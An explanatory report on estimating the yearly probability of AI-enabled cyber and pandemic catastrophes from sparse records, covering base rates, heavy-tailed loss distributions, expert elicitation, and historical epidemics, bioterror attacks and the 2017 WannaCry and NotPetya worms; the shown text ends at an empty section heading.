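# Forecasting AI-related cyber and pandemic catastrophes from sparse historical records

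## What is being forecast, and what is a base rate for?

Researchers who forecast AI-related catastrophes estimate how likely human-caused epidemics and cyberattacks costing tens of billions of dollars are in a given year, and how much those probabilities change as AI systems become more capable. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting the thousands that happen every year. But there is no known epidemic caused with the help of AI, and only a handful of cyberattacks have caused tens of billions of dollars in damage, the best known of them in 2017.

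### The events and their thresholds

A forecast needs an event that either happens or does not, so each research team sets a threshold. For epidemics, the threshold is usually 100,000 deaths. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and skilled forecasters, on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the question: how likely is a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028?

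For cyberattacks, the thresholds are in dollars. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers without the attacker having to break into each one. They mainly ask about a worm that destroys or locks up data and does at least $10 billion of damage, roughly what they think the NotPetya worm cost in 2017. They estimate that a worst-case version of such an attack could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

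Small changes in a question's wording produce large changes in the answer. If ten worms each cause $1 billion of damage in a year, the annual total is $10 billion, but no single worm has caused that much. Halstead and Righetti asked about both quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance. The median expert in the epidemic survey gave 0.3% a year. Both figures can be right because the events, the periods and the role of AI all differ.

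Neither the epidemic question nor the worm question requires proof that AI played a part. Forecasters give one probability for a reference case and another for a world in which AI has a stated capability. The difference between the two is the estimate of how much AI adds to the risk.

### Reading a record of losses

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per year. The table below uses invented data covering fifty years of one type of attack in one country, with at most one attack a year. It then shows three ways of looking at the coming year.

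| Cost of the year's attack | Years in the record | Next year if nothing changes | Next year if attacks come twice as often | Next year if half the attacks below $100 billion cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40 | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| $1 billion | 7 | 14% | 28% | 7% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| $100 billion | 1 | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Ten attacks in fifty years give a base rate of 0.2 attacks a year. If next year resembles the past, the annual probability of an attack is 20%. For most purposes that number is too coarse, because it counts a $1 billion attack the same as a $100 billion one. The exceedance probability distinguishes them by giving the chance that harm in a period is larger than a stated amount. In this example, the annual chance is 6% for harm above $5 billion and 2% for harm above $50 billion.

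The attacks in the record cost $127 billion, and one of them accounts for 79% of that total. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up most of the harm. The bottom row shows the tail risk, which is the risk of rare outcomes far larger than the usual ones. The average depends heavily on whether the record includes such an outcome. The yearly cost averages about $2.5 billion over all fifty years, but about $0.55 billion without the worst year. A record covering only twenty of those years would probably have missed the worst one.

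Each of the three right-hand columns is a forward distribution, a set of probabilities over how much harm a future period will bring. A single best guess would be useless here because the most likely outcome in every column is no attack. Real surveys also collect distributions. Halstead and Righetti had respondents spread their probability over bands of total worm damage in 2026. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) put 35% on damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and 0.1% on damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The first band adds at most $0.35 billion to the expected loss, while the second adds at least $1 billion. Most of the expected harm therefore depends on a probability so small that few people could say whether they meant 0.1% or 0.02%.

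### Two ways in which AI changes a forecast

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. The first two terms determine how often catastrophes happen, and the third determines how severe they are. AI can affect either the frequency or the severity.

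For frequency, Murray and colleagues count the people or groups who might attack and the attempts each makes in a year. A capable AI system could draw in less skilled attackers, let each attacker try more often, and help more attempts succeed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. In its central scenario, AI changes only how often these epidemics occur. More people become able to carry out such an attack and a somewhat larger share of them try, but an epidemic that takes hold kills 2.5 million people with or without AI.

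Murray and colleagues give a larger ransom as an example of greater severity. Respondents in the worm survey thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to do massive damage by accident, through poor targeting, so wider access could make attacks more common and the typical attack worse.

In the last two columns of the invented table, doubling the number of attacks raises the expected loss from $2.5 billion to about $5.1 billion, and making attacks costlier raises it to about $5.0 billion. Either change doubles the chance of a $100 billion year to 4%. An observer would notice the doubled number of attacks within some years but could easily miss the increase in cost per attack, because the count would stay the same and bad years would still be rare. A flat count of incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI has not changed the risk. If both changes happen at once, their effects multiply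 and the expected loss rises to nearly $10 billion.

A base rate applies to the future only to the extent that attackers, their abilities and the defences they face stay similar. That assumption was shaky for cyberattacks even before AI. Halstead and Righetti recount that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, and the recent major attacks have come from states. AI weakens the assumption further. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss the Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method that brought actuarial-style calculation to corporate cyber losses. They argue that it suits human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable but cannot represent capabilities that grow quickly. It is also uncertain whether AI will raise or lower the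 rate of attacks that succeed, because defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws first.

A base rate is the usual starting point for the baseline risk, the estimated risk if AI systems gave attackers no further capability. Researchers then estimate the uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do, or in the resulting risk, because of access to AI. Studies can use different baselines, which matters when comparing their results. Halstead and Righetti assume no further improvement in AI, whereas Murray and colleagues assume attackers who make little or no use of AI. The difference between these two baselines grows as attackers come to rely on the AI systems they already have.

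A base rate can also be used to check judgement. Halstead and Righetti added up the worm damage implied by their respondents' baseline answers and got totals about ten times higher than past losses would suggest. They called those totals implausible and gave more weight to their other methods. Even a record with no events can help. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk so far.

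### Substitutes for a long record

In a poll, researchers ask specialists and experienced forecasters directly for the probability of a catastrophe. In a risk model, they split the catastrophe into steps, make an estimate for each, and combine the estimates. They can also use a proxy measure, which is something they can observe, such as a test score or reported losses, in place of catastrophes too rare to count.

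The losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reports each year are one such proxy, and at nearly $21 billion for 2025 they are large enough to track. But they combine many separate crimes, and a steady rise in fraud need not make a catastrophic worm more likely. Test scores have a different weakness. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output, because a high score on hacking tasks doesn't show who would attack whom, or at what cost.

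All three substitutes rely on human judgement at some point. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect it, by asking specialists for probabilities and combining their answers. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Murray and colleagues use a modified version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, the experts revise them in private, and the organisers combine only the revised set. For each quantity, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for a range and their confidence in it is meant to curb overconfidence.

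Specialists in viruses or software exploits seldom have practice in telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% one, so many surveys also recruit superforecasters, who are good with probabilities but know less biology. Organisers usually report each group's median. Halstead and Righetti cite research in which a group's pooled answer is more accurate than its members' individual answers, because errors cancel. This works only when the errors point in different directions. If everyone in the group has drawn the same wrong lesson from the same sparse record, the median will be wrong too, and a round of discussion may make the agreement look firmer than it is.

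Many of the forecasts in these surveys are conditional, meaning that they give a probability assuming some other event has happened. In the epidemic survey, the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Turning the 1.5% into an overall forecast also requires the probability that AI passes the test and the probability of an epidemic if it does not. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives an epidemic a 1.5% chance if AI passes and a 0.2% chance if it does not, and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The overall forecast is then 0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 0.2%, or 0.85%.

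A conditional forecast also combines the effect of the condition with what the condition suggests about other risks. Some respondents to the worm survey reasoned that if AI could raise moderately skilled hackers to a given level, better-resourced groups had probably advanced too. Only part of the increase in their forecasts is therefore the effect of that one capability, and the rest reflects what else they would infer from it. The Forecasting Research Institute is careful on this point and claims only that its scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress partially identify the additional risk.

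Risk models must also combine several uncertain estimates into one. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is between 5% and 20%, and the damage is between $1 billion and $100 billion. Multiplying two best guesses would hide how wide those ranges are. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer instead draws a chance and a damage figure at random from their ranges, multiplies them and stores the result, repeating this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results gives a 90% interval for the expected loss. In the worm study, those intervals span a factor of ten to a hundred, whether the inputs came from Halstead and Righetti themselves, the experts or the superforecasters.

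The simulation adds no information beyond its inputs. It will understate the risk of bad outcomes if it draws inputs separately when they depend on each other, as when the same advance in AI makes an attack both more likely to succeed and more destructive. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such dependencies.

### Who uses the results

AI developers test their systems for dangerous skills and have to decide what level of skill calls for safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage, and a forecast can translate a test result into an estimate of damage in dollars. Righetti valued the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in his central scenario at about $100 billion and concluded that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose because his figure averages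 over many possible years, most without an epidemic, while the threshold describes how much harm a capability could do.

Governments have begun to ask for risk estimates without settling how to make them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the phrase. The British government's National Risk Register places threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

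The dollar thresholds specify a size of harm but not how often harm of that size is tolerable. A complete limit specifies both, as in aviation. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

Insurers need the expected loss to help set premiums and the exceedance probability to help decide how much capital to hold against a bad year. In the invented table, premiums set at the average loss would bring in about $2.5 billion a year, but the insurer would need $100 billion if the worst attack came early.

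## What does the record of pandemics contain?

The record of natural epidemics has hundreds of entries, some with death tolls in the tens of millions. The list of outbreaks that people started, through an attack or an accident, is far shorter, and most of those outbreaks killed fewer than a hundred people. Statisticians can fit a curve to the natural record, but the human-caused record has too few events for that. Scientists also still disagree about whether the two largest outbreaks that may have been human-caused belong on the list.

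### Epidemics since 429 BC

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death killed an estimated 137.5 million people, nearly 40% of the deaths in the dataset.

A power law fitted to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths has an estimated exponent α of 0.62, where the probability that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−α) for large x. The probability of exceeding a given death toll therefore falls slowly, to about a quarter when the toll is ten times as high. Because α is below one, the average death toll also keeps growing as more epidemics enter the data.

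Only 25 of the 72 epidemics are large enough to be included in that fit. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, calculated the average toll of epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people under eleven assumptions about how the curve behaves near its upper limit, the world's population. The results ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million deaths. No epidemic on record is large enough to show which assumption is right.

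The list also has obvious gaps. Only 12 of the 72 epidemics began before 1500, and there are no entries between 737 and 1331, although it is very likely that some epidemic killed 1,000 people in those six centuries. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by randomly changing each death toll by up to 20% and by removing up to seven epidemics, and α stayed below one. But their estimates for the 1918 influenza run from 17 million to 100 million deaths, a much wider range than 20% either way. They report that using the low or high estimates also produces a heavy tail. The finding of a heavy tail therefore seems safe, but the exact exponent is much less certain.

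In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled records of 476 epidemics since 1600 and used the 395 that occurred by 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and drugs had ended some of them, and they wanted to measure how diseases behave without such treatments. They also left out ongoing epidemics, including HIV/AIDS and COVID-19.

Death counts exist for 182 of the 395 epidemics. For another 108, historians know only that fewer than 10,000 people died in each. The remaining 105 have dates but no death toll, and Marani and colleagues treated them as small based on historical descriptions. Data from 151 epidemics determined the shape of their curve.

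An epidemic's intensity is its deaths per year divided by the world's population when it began. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. COVID-19 killed 0.33 per thousand per year over its first 72 weeks, based on reported deaths. The curve fitted to epidemic intensities has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71.

### The yearly chance of another COVID-19

This kind of curve gives the chance that an epidemic is severe once it has started. To get a yearly probability, Marani and colleagues also needed the number of new epidemics per year. If a fraction H of epidemics exceeds a given intensity and n epidemics start in a year, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − (1 − H)^n. They averaged this probability over 2000 to 2019, using the number of epidemics recorded each year.

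The curve puts H at about 2.6% for the intensity of COVID-19. The yearly probability of an epidemic at least that intense is 0.78%, or once in 129 years, with a 95% interval of 120 to 140 years. Dividing 0.78% by 2.6% implies roughly one new epidemic every three years. At that recent rate, an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza is expected once in 877 years. At the rate around 1918, it is expected once in 181 years, because new epidemics were then about five times as frequent in the data.

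These are corrected numbers. In the original article, Marani and colleagues estimated that a COVID-scale epidemic occurs once in 59 years, with an interval of 55 to 64 years, and a 1918-scale one once in 400 years. They later added revised code to their public dataset to fix an error, and the journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023. The old and new intervals do not overlap. Both are narrow because they allow only for errors in the historical records, which the researchers simulated by changing each observation by up to 50%, and not for a wrong model or a mistake in the code. A conventional method that assumes a constant rate of epidemics gives an estimate of once in 235 years for a 1918-scale event, well outside the corrected interval of 730 to 1,081 years.

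The summary box of the corrected article still gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. The corrected figure is 17%, for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19. Marani and colleagues chose that multiple because modelling suggested that, in some countries, up to eight times as many people would have died without lockdowns and similar measures. A pandemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was is expected once in 129 years, which implies a chance of about 54% over a century.

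Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) gave a much higher estimate in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development. They put the chance of an epidemic with the death toll of COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. In a book chapter with the same title, Madhav and colleagues describe the method, a Monte Carlo simulation similar to the catastrophe models that insurers use for earthquakes and floods. The company Ginkgo Biosecurity simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, with each outbreak spreading through a model of the world's population.

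About half of the simulated outbreaks of respiratory disease are tiny, killing 120 people on average. The 1.4% that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all deaths. Respiratory epidemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year across the 100,000 versions.

The 2–3% figure is hard to reconcile with the chapter's tables. There, a yearly probability of 2–3% corresponds to an epidemic that kills roughly 20 to 35 million people, and the yearly probability of one that kills more than 8 million is 4.5%. The mismatch may be partly due to how a COVID-scale death toll is defined. Madhav and colleagues cite the 6.5 million deaths reported by the end of 2022, but their simulations also count unreported deaths. They estimate that COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, and in the tables an epidemic of that size has a probability of about 4% a year.

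| | Marani and colleagues (corrected) | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, and the number of new ones from 2000 to 2019 | 100,000 simulated versions of one year |
| Measure of size | Deaths per year as a share of world population | Total deaths |
| COVID-scale epidemic, per year | 0.78% (0.71–0.83%) | 2–3% |
| 1918-scale epidemic, per year | 0.11% (0.09–0.14%) | About 0.4% |

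The last entry is an interpolation. An epidemic as intense as that of 1918 and lasting three years would kill about 130 million people today, and the tables give yearly probabilities of 0.5% for a toll of 110 million and 0.3% for 150 million. On both rows, the two teams' estimates differ by a factor of about three or four, far more than the interval around the historical estimate allows. The simulations have intervals too, typically 5–20% of the estimated value, but these reflect only the random variation between simulated years. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge this, and give no interval for the average yearly toll because it might convey false precision.

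### How far old epidemics apply today

Even recent death counts are poor. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.8 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.42 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The ratio of excess to reported deaths was about ten to one in India and 1.1 to one in the United States. Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 occurs once in 129 years. Doubling COVID-19's intensity to allow for unreported deaths would change that to about once in 210 years. Correcting for undercounted deaths in older epidemics would shorten the interval by an unknown amount.

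Medicine has also changed a great deal. Marani and colleagues combine the severity of epidemics before 1945 with their frequency after 2000, in effect applying pre-war death rates to modern outbreaks. Many of the large epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list were plague, cholera or smallpox. Antibiotics and clean water now control plague and cholera, and vaccination eradicated smallpox. The old record therefore overstates the danger of those diseases today, but we can infer little from this about a new respiratory virus for which no vaccine exists.

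Faster travel has the opposite effect. Madhav and colleagues report that in 2003 one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people with SARS, six of whom then flew to five countries. Outbreaks began within days in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto, whereas a medieval plague took years to travel that far.

Because the world's population has grown, anyone comparing pandemics has to choose between counting deaths and measuring the share of humanity killed. The Antonine plague of the second century killed about 7.5 million people out of 202 million. Cirillo and Taleb calculate that the same share of today's population would be about 283 million. We can only guess whether such a plague would kill the same share of a richer and more crowded world.

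It isn't clear whether the risk is rising or falling. The epidemics that Marani and colleagues counted have become less frequent since 1918, but they cite research finding that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000. If the rate of emergence tripled, they calculate, a 1918-scale epidemic would be expected once in 292 years. Madhav and colleagues looked at outbreaks of diseases that had jumped from animals to people, and the tail of the distribution grew heavier as they extended the data from 1995 to 2010 and then to 2020. Outbreaks may have become more severe, or the longer record may include more of the rare large ones. Madhav and colleagues think both explanations are likely.

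The record also depends on which diseases researchers count. HIV/AIDS has killed about 30 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's figures, more than any other epidemic since 1900 except the 1918 influenza. The other two teams exclude it, one because it has not ended and the other because it is now a permanent presence.

### Outbreaks that people caused

Righetti describes bioterrorist attacks as historically very rare. The best-known attacks and accidents are these:

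| Event | Cause | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, worldwide, 1977 | Disputed; probably a stored virus | About 700,000, by one common estimate |
| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Laboratory escape | 1 |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accident at a Soviet military facility | At least 66 |
| Salmonella, Oregon, 1984 | Attack by a religious group | 0 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990–1995 | Failed attacks by a religious group | 0 |
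| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Attack by post | 5 |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Laboratory infections | 1 |

In Oregon, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, repeatedly tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but these attempts caused no known deaths. It killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon. The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

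None of these attacks started an epidemic that spread from person to person, and terrorists are not known to have ever started one. Forecasters estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic can therefore use the attacks mainly as evidence of how often people try and how often they fail.

There is also no confirmed case of a deliberate epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The closest candidates are the Japanese army's attacks on Chinese towns with plague, cholera and other diseases during the Second World War. Estimates of the total deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, but they cover many separate outbreaks over several years, and wartime records are too poor to show that any single outbreak killed more than 100,000. A state at war carried out these attacks, so they are a weak guide to what a small group might do.

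Accidents are much more common than attacks. The microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike collected 4,079 laboratory infections from 1930 to 1978, of which 168 were fatal. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) lists published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. The two surveys can't show whether laboratories have become safer, because many accidents are never published and nobody has a good count of how many people work with dangerous pathogens or for how many hours.

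Almost all of these infections stopped with the worker or a few contacts. To estimate the risk of a pandemic, researchers multiply the rate of infections by the small chance that one spreads widely, but they have very little evidence about that chance. Righetti cites two 2015 estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents, one by the virologist Ron Fouchier and one by the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz, that differed vastly.

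### Two disputed origins

In 1977 a form of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier broke out in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It was nearly identical to strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, so most virologists infer that this one had been kept frozen for decades. Some suspect it escaped in a laboratory accident and others suspect a vaccine trial that went wrong, while few favour a deliberate release.

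Cirillo and Taleb's list omits the 1977 influenza. *Global health 2050*, a report on reducing premature deaths, counts at least four influenza pandemics between 1918 and COVID-19. The three usually counted are those of 1957, 1968 and 2009, so the fourth is presumably 1977. The same outbreak can be missing from one record, classed as natural in another and classed as human-caused in a third.

The origin of COVID-19 is a larger uncertainty. Many of the first known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, but the city also has a major laboratory that studies coronaviruses. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that most of the available evidence pointed to a jump from animals to people. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions,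 mostly with low confidence.

If the 1977 pandemic and COVID-19 were both natural, there has been no known human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in the past fifty years. If people caused one of them, the base rate is 2% a year, and if they caused both, it is 4%. A forecaster can also count each pandemic as a fraction of an event, equal to the probability that people caused it. For illustration, a 60% chance that people caused the 1977 pandemic and a 25% chance that a laboratory accident caused COVID-19 would give an expected count of 0.85 events in fifty years, or 1.7% a year. The median expert in the epidemic survey gave 0.3%. All of these rates are unreliable because the sample is so small, and the classification of COVID-19 alone can change the count from zero to one.

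The relevance of both pandemics depends on what is being forecast. If people caused them, they were probably accidents during research or vaccination. Counting them as human-caused would raise the estimated danger from laboratories a good deal, but the estimated danger from terrorists hardly at all. A forecaster who included them in a single rate for human-caused pandemics, then multiplied that rate by the uplift AI gives attackers, would wrongly apply the uplift to accidents.

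### Why the natural rate is a poor substitute

Natural epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, the usual threshold, are fairly common. Seven in Cirillo and Taleb's list began after 1900, a rate of about 6% a year. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, the yearly chance of a respiratory epidemic with more than 80,000 deaths is 6.8%. These two very different methods give similar estimates, which makes them an appealing starting point to adjust for human causes.

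The rates of natural and human-caused epidemics depend on different things. Natural epidemics become more likely as people clear forests, keep more livestock and come into contact with wild animals. The rate of attacks depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of them are able to, and how often someone stops them. The rate of accidents depends on the number of laboratories and how carefully they work. Any of the factors behind attacks and accidents could double without a change in the number of natural epidemics. Madhav and colleagues leave out both attacks and accidents because, they say, these would need separate modelling of terrorist groups and of safety practices in individual laboratories.

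People also hide outbreaks they cause. Health officials in Oregon at first blamed restaurant workers for the salmonella outbreak, and the truth came out only a year later, after the group's leader accused some of his followers. Soviet authorities blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat for more than a decade. Some human-caused outbreaks may therefore be recorded as natural, most likely small ones that nobody had much reason to investigate.

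Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to set common limits on the expected harm from AI systems in several fields. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biological attacks was too limited for a numerical estimate.

The record of natural pandemics is more useful for estimating severity than frequency, because a virus that is already spreading behaves the same way no matter who released it. But an attacker might choose an unusually dangerous pathogen, or might fail to produce one that spreads well. Righetti's 90% interval for deaths from a lone attacker's epidemic, once it takes hold, is 100,000 to 10 million. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, epidemics with more than 8 million deaths account for about 97% of all deaths from respiratory disease. If deaths from human-caused epidemics are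 similarly concentrated in the largest events, most of the expected deaths would come from epidemics near or above the top of Righetti's range.

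## What does the record of cyber catastrophes contain?

The record of cyber catastrophes is less than thirty years long. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in total. Published cost estimates for the same attack can differ by a factor of ten or more. The best evidence is for two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya.

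### The two worms of 2017

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. By the end of June, attackers had used them in two worms.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling describes how staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) found their files encrypted and a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The worm reached 150 countries and infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. A security researcher then found and activated a kill switch in its code, which stopped most of the damage. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money, but the payment system was faulty and took in only about $250,000.

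Russia released NotPetya in June to damage Ukraine, which had about three quarters of the infections. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files. According to a Ukrainian official, about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and half of those were beyond repair. The worm reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through one computer in its Ukrainian operation and nearly wiped all of the company's data. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

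Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. They found only one academic study of NotPetya's cost that explained its method, and no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost.

### How researchers estimate the damage

A worm has direct costs for the organisations it infects, such as lost business, repairs and legal payouts, and indirect costs for their customers and suppliers, who may lose orders without being infected. The academic study of NotPetya, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), covers both. They found eight firms outside Ukraine, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, that had reported losses totalling $1.8 billion. They then compared 233 customers of those firms with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country. As a share of assets, the customers' profits fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the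 comparison group, a loss of about $7.3 billion on a conservative reading. They found no significant effect on the firms' 320 suppliers.

The study's total for losses from NotPetya is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. About 80% of that is a statistical estimate of losses at companies that NotPetya hit only through their suppliers. This estimate could be too high, because customers who can't buy from one firm often buy from a rival. If the rival is in the comparison group, its gain makes the victims' loss look larger. Some sales were also delayed rather than lost. The skincare company Beiersdorf, for example, reported that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next. But the study leaves out governments, hospitals and every Ukrainian company. Halstead and Righetti calculate that including them would raise the total to roughly $17 billion.

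A second estimate of NotPetya's damage starts from a statement by Ukraine's finance minister that losses could reach "up to" 0.5% of the country's GDP. Treating that upper limit as the actual loss, about $560 million, and dividing by 500,000 infections gives about $1,100 per computer. If an infection costs proportionally more in richer countries, the worldwide total is $2.6 billion. Both inputs are weak. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* reports that no method for the minister's figure seems to be available, and the number of infections comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped.

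For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti got an upper limit by assuming that each infected computer cost about $17,000, as with NotPetya. They got a lower figure of about $1 billion by taking a study's estimate that the attack cost English hospitals £6 million and scaling it up to the rest of the NHS and then to the world, but they have little confidence in the result. Starting from the same £6 million, they get $4.4 billion if WannaCry cost the world economy the same share as it cost the NHS budget. The British health department estimated the NHS's costs at £92 million, which would imply $68 billion worldwide.

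| Worm | Basis of the estimate | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Losses at eight firms and their customers | $9.1 billion |
| NotPetya | The same, with missing victims added | About $17 billion |
| NotPetya | Ukrainian minister's claim, scaled to other countries | $2.6 billion |
| NotPetya | White House statement, no published calculation | $10 billion |
| NotPetya | Range from researchers at RAND, a think tank | $3 billion to $57 billion |
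| WannaCry | NotPetya's cost per infected computer | $4 billion at most |
| WannaCry | Costs at English hospitals, scaled up | About $1 billion |
| WannaCry | Risk-modelling company Cyence, no calculation found | $4 billion or $8 billion |

The often-quoted figure of $10 billion for NotPetya comes from Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser. It is close to the academic estimate, but nobody outside the government can check how he arrived at it. Halstead and Righetti give a range of $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry and use the low end as their headline figure.

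Dollar totals also understate the harm to poor countries. Ukraine's income per person in 2017 was a tenth to a twentieth of that in other affected countries, so its losses look small even though it had most of the infected computers.

### What the worms could have cost

WannaCry's kill switch was a mistake by its makers, and NotPetya's makers designed it to hit one country. A month or two before the attacks, Microsoft had also released a fix for the flaw that both worms used. Halstead and Righetti therefore tried to estimate what worse versions of the worms would have cost in 2017.

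Before the kill switch, WannaCry infections doubled about every 1.2 hours. Ten more hours at that rate, with no computers patched, would have brought the totals to 78 million infected computers and $674 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti think these figures are far too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of computers to infect, and defenders have time to disconnect their machines. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close.

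Halstead and Righetti's other methods gave very different estimates. A loss of 0.5% of GDP in every country would total $408 billion. Replacing 5% of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion, although they report it as $25 billion. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's published three scenarios in which a worm encrypts tens of millions of computers, with losses ranging from $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti settled on an estimate on the order of $100 billion, mostly because of these scenarios. The scenarios are partly opaque, and they assume that the worm spreads by email, which is slower than WannaCry's method.

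These calculations can't give a precise worst case, but they show how much luck affected the record. WannaCry caused $1 billion in losses, but might have caused many times more if a few lines of its code had been different. The recorded loss may therefore be a poor guide to what a similar attack would do.

### The worm years

Large worm attacks were once much more common. An earlier edition of Johansmeyer's list, which Halstead and Righetti studied in detail, includes 17 worms, 13 of which appeared between 1999 and 2004. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers within ten days in 2000, and its author apparently released it to prove his skill. In 2003, SQL Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

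Most of these early worms spread through email attachments that someone had to open. They did damage mainly by clogging networks, and only four of the 17, including the two from 2017, destroyed or encrypted data. The worms are therefore good evidence that many people were willing to release them, but weaker evidence of how much damage a destructive worm does.

Software companies responded to the attacks. Microsoft began releasing security fixes on a regular schedule in 2003. A year later it made updates the default for Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Email filters also improved. As a result, malware took more work to write. In one sample, the average effort rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU took one person an estimated two weeks. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work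 with state-level skill.

The only worms on the list after 2008 are WannaCry and NotPetya. Both depended on the same leak, so they are not independent events, which affects any yearly rate computed from them.

### A catalogue built from web searches

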